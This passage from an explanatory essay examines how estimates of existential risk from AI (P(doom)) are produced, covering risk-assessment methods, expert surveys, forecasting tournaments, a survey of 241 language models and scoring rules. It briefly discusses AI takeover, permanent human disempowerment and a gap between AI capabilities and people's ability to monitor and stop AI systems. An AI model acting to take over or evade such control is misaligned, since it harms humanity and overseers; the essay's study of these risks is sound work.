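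If each event goes into the first of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories that fits, the categories don't overlap and their probabilities add up to the total, so an estimate of 1% for each would make 5%. Carlsmith's argument mostly concerns the AI's own intentions, so he could be right about it and still leave out most of the danger from AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised this problem. A narrow definition of misaligned AI moves some of the risk into other categories, and readers who see only the smaller number may feel safer than they should. But Critch and Tsimerman count only deaths, so their list leaves out permanent disempowerment without killing, which Carlsmith includes.

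After listing failures, engineers estimate how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the approach of the 1975 reactor study to AI. Assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society, choose a band for the likelihood and severity of each path, and write down their evidence and assumptions. This makes it easier for others to find the step they disagree with. But many steps towards an AI catastrophe have no failure records, so assessors have to choose a band by judgement.

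In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability of extinction. They say their analysis is not a formal engineering one, in which assessors score each failure for how often it occurs and how easily people can detect it. They describe a sequence that begins with a hazard involving AI, followed by serious real-world effects, their spread, a failure to intervene, a catastrophe for civilisation, and a failure to recover. Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, a study showing that a model can find software flaws supports an early step but provides little evidence about whether scattered populations would survive a global disaster.

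Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying the same factors for every kind of catastrophe. A terrorist may need an AI system with little autonomy, and an AI takeover needs no terrorist. A slow loss of power may not involve a disaster at all, since people could hand over decisions one at a time until they had no realistic way to take them back. They also define a "capability–control gap",

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

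the difference at time *t* between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and stop them. Nobody can calculate *G* at present, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. METR's time horizon is a rough measure of part of the first. The second has nothing comparable, which is a large part of why better measurements of AI have not brought estimates of P(doom) closer together.

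### Predicting what nobody has discovered

All these methods assume that people can say something useful about technology that doesn't exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to doubt this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

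In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what is not yet knowable. People in 1900, for example, had no view on how likely nuclear power or the internet was because they hadn't thought of either. On this view, we can predict an asteroid's path but not the outcome of building superintelligence, because that outcome depends on ideas people will have in the meantime, including ideas about how to control it. An estimate such as a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI would therefore be prophecy.

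Popper's argument shows that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but it leaves open whether people can estimate how likely a discovery is. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials eventually wins approval, and companies plan around such figures without knowing what the trials will find. Trends can also continue through inventions that nobody foresaw. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted rapid growth in the number of components on a chip. Growth continued for decades, though somewhat more slowly than he first expected, through manufacturing methods he couldn't have described.

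Some effects of a buildable technology can be predicted before anyone builds it. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum explaining that a uranium-235 bomb was possible. They thought less than a kilogram might be enough to sustain an explosion, when a bare sphere needs about 50. But they were right that the bomb would work and that its radiation would kill civilians far from the blast, five years before anyone built one. They also suggested that the threat of retaliation might be the only effective defence, but calculations about uranium could not establish whether that threat would keep the peace.

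Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Popper and Deutsch's objection barely weakens the claim that very capable AI is buildable, which researchers can now support with a trend as well as a physical argument. The objection is much stronger against any precise figure for whether people will be able to control such systems, because nobody has earlier attempts to control something more intelligent than humanity to count, as drug companies have earlier trials. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment is partly a guess about future research, and he acknowledged in 2021 that 50 years is a long time to make progress.

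## Surveys and tournaments of experts, and the same question put to AI models

Carlsmith chose all six of his figures himself, and someone else might have chosen very different ones. One remedy is to ask many people and combine their answers, so that overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Researchers have done this with thousands of AI scientists and, more recently, with AI models. The results are good evidence of what people believe, but they are evidence about the risk only to the extent that people's mistakes are independent of each other.

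### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results.

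Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covered only catastrophes that result from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. In a separate question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability between five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

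| Question | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, e.g. extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second row looks incoherent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. People may find a catastrophe more believable when the question tells them how it would happen, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people choose round numbers. In the general version, 53% of respondents answered below 10% and the median was 5%, so at most about 3% can have chosen a number between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in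 that range, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or more. The share who did so differed by only four percentage points between the two versions, which could well be chance in groups of this size.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. It is 5% whether five people answer 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 6% or 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The researchers' answers were more like the second set. On the general question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. A newspaper could therefore report either 5% or 16% from the same replies. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would have to use the mean, for the reason given earlier about averaging over safe and dangerous worlds.

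The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%. This is odd, because the question includes bad outcomes other than extinction and assumes that people build the machines, both of which should raise the probability. The format may be responsible. Respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes, which raises the partition problem again, since people who are unsure tend to give something to each option on a list.

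Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when machines would outperform people. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so Grace and colleagues suspect that much of the 69-year gap comes from the phrasing.

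### Whether 5% means 5%

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, the expected arrival of machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps researchers don't think an earlier arrival makes catastrophe more likely, or perhaps they write "5%" for anything they consider unlikely but worth worrying about.

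How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. In one experiment, researchers showed members of the public the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, then asked them for the probability of human extinction in the form "1 in X". Their typical answer was nearly a million times lower than that of people asked for a percentage.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to critics of the survey, argues that asking for percentages is unlikely to have distorted the researchers' answers much. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument addresses rounding, but it is less convincing if many people have no number in mind until they see the question, because a percentage sign could then suggest to them that sensible answers lie between 1 and 99. Grace also says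 that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest.

### Who replied

Only 15% of the people contacted took part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have given lower estimates if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question and the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI.

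About half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 5%. If only a quarter of all AI researchers held that view, the worried ones would have to be three times as likely to reply to produce this result, for instance if 30% of them replied and only 10% of the others did. That would be a big difference. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, the organisers paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, which is a much smaller gap, though opinions about AI might affect willingness to answer more than gender does.

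The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of such machines also had a median of 5%. Their reason for taking part can't have been that they were already campaigning about it. But this also makes the figure less informative, because if people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't draw on much expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, likewise found that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

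The 2023 figures are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion. Neither result gives a probability of catastrophe, because a person could want a slowdown if they put the risk at 2% or oppose one if they put it at 20%.

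### A tournament that paid people to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tried to improve on surveys, which collect opinions that nobody has challenged, by having participants argue with each other. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years.

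Participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, so they gave bonuses for things they could measure sooner, namely explanations that changed other participants' minds and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

| Group | Median probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 95% confidence interval for the median |
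|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1–4% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The confidence intervals estimate how much a group's median might have differed with another sample of similar people. They don't give the range within which the true risk probably lies, and individual answers varied much more widely than the intervals. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%.

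The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of argument changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants and despite the financial incentives. In the comments below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waited so long for a reply that their memory of the reasoning had faded. Another wanted live conversations instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

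More time would probably not have brought the forecasters into agreement. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead author describes a later project in which 22 people spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still barely converged. In the tournament, people who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Their P(doom) may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI would do little to change.

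How people came to be in each group also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had probably specialised in existential risk because they already thought it was high. So the gap between 0.38% and 3% could arise because learning about AI makes people more worried, or because worried people choose to learn about AI. Forecasters who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities, but predicting those answers well is very different from estimating the risk of extinction accurately.

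Ezra Karger, the lead author, warned in the interview that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so all the figures could be too high or too low. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT's release, and AI has since advanced faster than most of its participants expected.

### What experts forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members as coming from industry, academia and policy. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's population within five years. The 2022 tournament had included a question about nearly the same event. The institute reports the experts' overall medians in *Automating Catastrophic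 Risk Forecasts* (2026) and their answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
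| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most of humanity could survive a catastrophe of this size and recover, so none of these figures is a P(doom). In 2022, the AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about a quarter as likely as such a catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. If the 2026 panel assumed a similar ratio, its 5% by 2100 would correspond to about a 1% chance of extinction. The panel's 2% by 2050, like AIRO's forecasts, is incompatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, even though the panel and Hubinger describe different events.

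The experts of 2026 gave lower figures for 2050 and 2100 than those of 2022, although AI had advanced greatly in between. The organisers recruited different people in different ways each time, so the lower figures don't show that experts had become less worried. The panel's answers for slow and rapid progress are more informative because the same people gave both. Their median for 2050 is five times as high in the scenario where AI can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical work by 2030 as in the one where it remains a capable assistant. For a reader who is confident about the pace of progress, those rows are more useful than the overall median.

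The panel's experts and superforecasters disagreed about the worst outcomes but gave similar estimates for smaller ones. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. In explaining their estimates for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, some forecasters wrote that earlier disasters would lead to protective rules before anything could kill that many people. Carlsmith similarly doubted whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment.

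Lowering the threshold for catastrophe can greatly change the estimate. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of these, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. This 10% is therefore not comparable with Hubinger's, which refers to the end of humanity.

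Even the organisers of a survey can misstate what a number means. In an earlier wave, panel members predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI. The average prediction for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the first version of the report presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress until critics objected. The institute then corrected the wording.

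### An audience that chose to come

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation with him of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

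The question was the general one from the 2023 survey, with an added instruction to assume that companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The extra instruction must account for some of the difference, and two and a half years of progress in AI may account for some too. The answer scale may also have contributed, since it offered seven ranges, of which the lowest was "under 5%" and four began at 40% or higher. But the simplest explanation is that people who attend a talk about a book with that title are unusually likely to be worried already.

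After the talk, the audience's median estimate was between 60% and 80%. Of the 35 people who moved to a different range, 29 moved up. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. This pattern fits the tournament, where most participants had already made up their minds or were practised at forecasting. It also shows that an hour with one persuasive speaker can noticeably raise a newcomer's estimate, at least immediately afterwards. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, and the results don't show whether their second answers were more accurate than their first.

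Self-selection is easy to see here because the invitation included the talk's title. It also occurs, less visibly, wherever people choose or avoid a career in AI safety because of their beliefs about the danger.

### The same question put to 241 AI models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning-length settings, and Kauk averaged the five answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%.

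The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the human researchers. This comparison slightly understates the models' spread, because each model's estimate is an average of five answers, which smooths out random variation, while each researcher answered only once. Kauk's figures for how much a model's answers vary between runs imply that single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only about a quarter of the human figure.

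Kauk thinks the 241 models' answers of close to 10% are unlikely to be independent judgements, and there are good reasons to agree. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including newspaper stories about P(doom) and very probably the 2023 survey itself. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Many of the models are also closely related, since the 241 came from 33 developers, and developers use similar methods to make them give moderate, acceptable answers. The answers from models released since March 2026 are even closer together than those from older models, as one would expect if their training has become more alike.

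Two results are harder to explain as models repeating published opinion. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. And when models reasoned for as long as possible, their best estimates barely changed but their upper limits rose by nearly three percentage points. Kauk suggests that capable models might be starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities. But they may also just be better at reproducing what well-informed people have written, and those who write about this subject are often worried. Kauk proposes training models without any published estimates to see whether they still give 10%, which could help to separate these explanations.

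### Why more answers may not help

An average of expert predictions can be far more accurate than any single prediction in it, if each person knows a little and their mistakes are independent. Shendruk's claim that combining predictions is "just turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number" is therefore too sweeping. But the requirement that mistakes be independent is hard to meet.

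Suppose a group of people estimate the length of a river. Each relies on an atlas that is typically wrong by 20 km, and each also makes a personal mistake, typically of another 20 km, in reading it. If everyone owns a different atlas, both kinds of error shrink as more people join. If they all own the same atlas, only the personal mistakes do. With *n* people sharing one atlas, the typical error of the average is

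√(20² + 20²/*n*) km.

| People | Typical error with separate atlases | Typical error with the same atlas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 km | 28 km |
| 10 | 9 km | 21 km |
| 100 | 2.8 km | 20.1 km |
| 1,000 | 0.9 km | 20.01 km |

A hundred people with the same atlas do about as well as two people with separate ones, and adding more people with that same atlas would not get the error below 20 km. The group would not notice the shared error, because it moves every answer in the same direction and so doesn't add to the disagreement between them. If they read maps very carefully, their answers would be almost identical and the average would still be out by 20 km.

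A wide spread of estimates is therefore more informative than a narrow one. If researchers' answers range from 0% to 70%, most of them must be far from the best estimate, whatever it is. But 241 models that agree on a figure close to 10% may all be right or may all have drawn on the same source.

People share sources too. The tournament's organisers gave participants background material that included earlier forecasts and survey results, which may explain some of the agreement within its groups. Experts read each other's papers, and many learned about the problem from the same few books. Nobody knows how much of the error in their estimates is shared, because measuring it would require comparing the estimates with the truth. The dependence may be growing, since people increasingly ask language models for information. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe and asks a chatbot about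 it will probably get a figure near 10%, and could then repeat it in a later survey.

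## Whether a forecasting record carries over to existential catastrophe

People trust a weather forecaster with a long, accurate record even if they don't know how the forecaster arrives at each figure. A good record could make a P(doom) credible in the same way, without a reference class or a theory behind it. But if extinction happens, nobody will be left to record the result, so the forecaster has to earn trust on other questions, and that trust has to carry over to forecasts of extinction.

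A good forecasting record in one subject doesn't always carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record gives nobody a reason to expect aliens, because the two subjects are too different. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the stronger claim that even a very long record could not show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

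### Forecasters F and G

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* supports this claim with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows each probability and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is clearly better, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher than G.

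Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. The estimate has three steps:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε by logarithmic score and ε² by Brier score. Over all events, it is therefore of order ε² and ε³.
3. Each forecaster's score also depends on luck, with a variance of about 0.1 per event. Over *N* events, luck shifts the average by about √(0.1/*N*), which must be much smaller than F's advantage.

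*N* must then be of order 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a tendency to overestimate such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The third step depends on the set-up's assumption that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". F's events may happen to be harder to forecast than G's, and this luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, they get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, and most of the luck cancels out.

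The calculation for that case is new and does not come from the essay. Take an event with a true probability *p* below ε. If it happens, F's lead over G in logarithmic score changes by ln(*p*/ε), which is a loss. If it doesn't, F gains ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)), or about ε − *p*. Averaged over all events, F's lead per question is

∫₀^ε [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (ε − *p*)] d*p* = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4.

The variance of the lead comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen, and it is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected total lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

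*N*ε²/4 = 1.645 √(*N*ε²/4), so *N* = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

For the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and its variance is about ε⁴/3, which gives *N* = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants they leave out | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
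| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, counting only those below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low, because only about five of the thousand rare events would happen, and a normal curve describes such small counts poorly. Even so, roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities under 1% matter. The choice of scoring rule makes hardly any difference.

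A large exaggeration is much easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose there are *n* independent questions, each with a true probability of one in a million, and G says 1% every time. If nothing happens on any of them, the likelihood ratio in favour of F is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / 0.99ⁿ.

For *n* = 300 this is about 20, so the 300 questions favour F by about 20 to 1, because G's figures implied that about three of the events would happen and none did.

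The lack of 300 comparable questions is a bigger obstacle than the scoring rule. "Will AI cause human extinction this year?" resolves only once a year, and the years are not independent, because whatever prevents a catastrophe in one year will often still be there in the next. Forecasts about volcanoes or particle colliders could show that G exaggerates remote dangers in general, but G might do that and still be right about AI. Anyone who counts the results of extinction questions will also find that no extinction happened, whether the risk was 1% or one in a million. Tegmark and Bostrom identified this problem in the safety argument for colliders.

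Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters towards high figures. The logarithmic score infinitely penalises a forecast of zero if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of the plausible range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that the best forecast is the mean of the plausible values. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1%. About ten of every 1,000 such risks would materialise, so that figure isn't exaggerated.

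### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably do well on the next. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions of this kind. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

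| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence. But the same improvement in language models probably explains most of the results, and if the four questions amount to one, the ratio is only about three.

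Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups had expected green technology to advance much faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general, and correcting their AI forecasts by assuming faster progress everywhere would have made their climate forecasts worse.

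Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public but failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the combined forecasts still did not beat the trend formula. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such formulas. A formula that predicts no change would also score very well on extinction every year until extinction occurred.

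The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various existential risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. A small sample of questions measures each person's skill imprecisely, which would hide a weak relationship, but the results so far give no reason to favour either the optimists or the pessimists. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%.

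### Todd's scoring of more recent forecasts

Forecasters had another chance to predict AI progress after 2022, when its pace was easier to see. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

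| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

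Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, and those of most experts and superforecasters were even lower. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

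One of Todd's explanations is that progress had sped up after 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% would reach 20%, but he had expected about 12%.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest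 AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

These results weaken the common argument that P(doom) is low because superforecasters, who have the best records, give the lowest estimates. They earned those records mostly on geopolitics and economics. On AI, the most relevant subject here, they have done worse than people with less impressive records.

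Forecasters' underestimates of AI capabilities don't show that forecasts of catastrophe are too low by a similar amount. A benchmark score measures what a model can do, whereas a catastrophe also depends on what people let it do and whether they can stop it. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they badly underestimated what the models would be able to do. Capabilities can evidently improve rapidly for a while without changing much of the world.

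The medians from the 2026 expert panel give a rough idea of how much the error about speed should matter. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050 was 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 10% chance and treats everything else as slow. Their overall estimate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. If they then become certain that progress will be rapid, it rises to 5%. This is a large change, but to reach 20% or 30% they would also have to raise their estimate of how dangerous rapid progress is, which benchmark scores can't measure.

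### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

If a question won't resolve in time, forecasters can be scored against each other's forecasts instead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and aim for the truth should do the same, because that is their best way to predict its median.

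However, forecasters rewarded for matching each other can agree on an answer other than the truth. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead to the same number, they can expect to win only by answering 500 million.

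Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and Covid cases. The researchers offered one group bonuses for accuracy, measured by Brier score, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win money only in a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person considered plausible, the first group did slightly better than the second.

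The experiment therefore succeeded, but it tested an easier task than the one proposed. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that matching a fixed panel of experts differs from having groups predict each other. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how many American Covid deaths various policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so the review treats this study as a demonstration of the method and not a test of its accuracy.

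The mathematical argument for reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is independent and unbiased. To see what happens without that assumption, let *t* be a forecaster's own estimate of the truth and *m* the average they expect from everyone else. The forecaster loses α(*f* − *t*)² for reporting an *f* they think is wrong and π(*f* − *m*)² for differing from the others. Their best report is

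*f* = (α*t* + π*m*)/(α + π).

Suppose everyone else relies on the same flawed argument and reports 10%, while one forecaster has found the flaw and believes 1%. If that forecaster cares equally about the truth and the prize, they should report 5.5%. If they care nine times as much about the prize, they should report 9.1%. If nobody finds the flaw, everyone reports 10% and collects the full prize.

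Karger and colleagues anticipate this problem and answer that nobody will expect forecasters with strong records to be biased, because they are known to be well calibrated. That argument is reasonable for oil prices but circular for existential catastrophe, because it assumes that skill carries over from ordinary questions, which reciprocal scoring was meant to help establish. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. Forecasters in a future tournament could start from those figures and adjust them a little, and their answers might move closer together without any new evidence.

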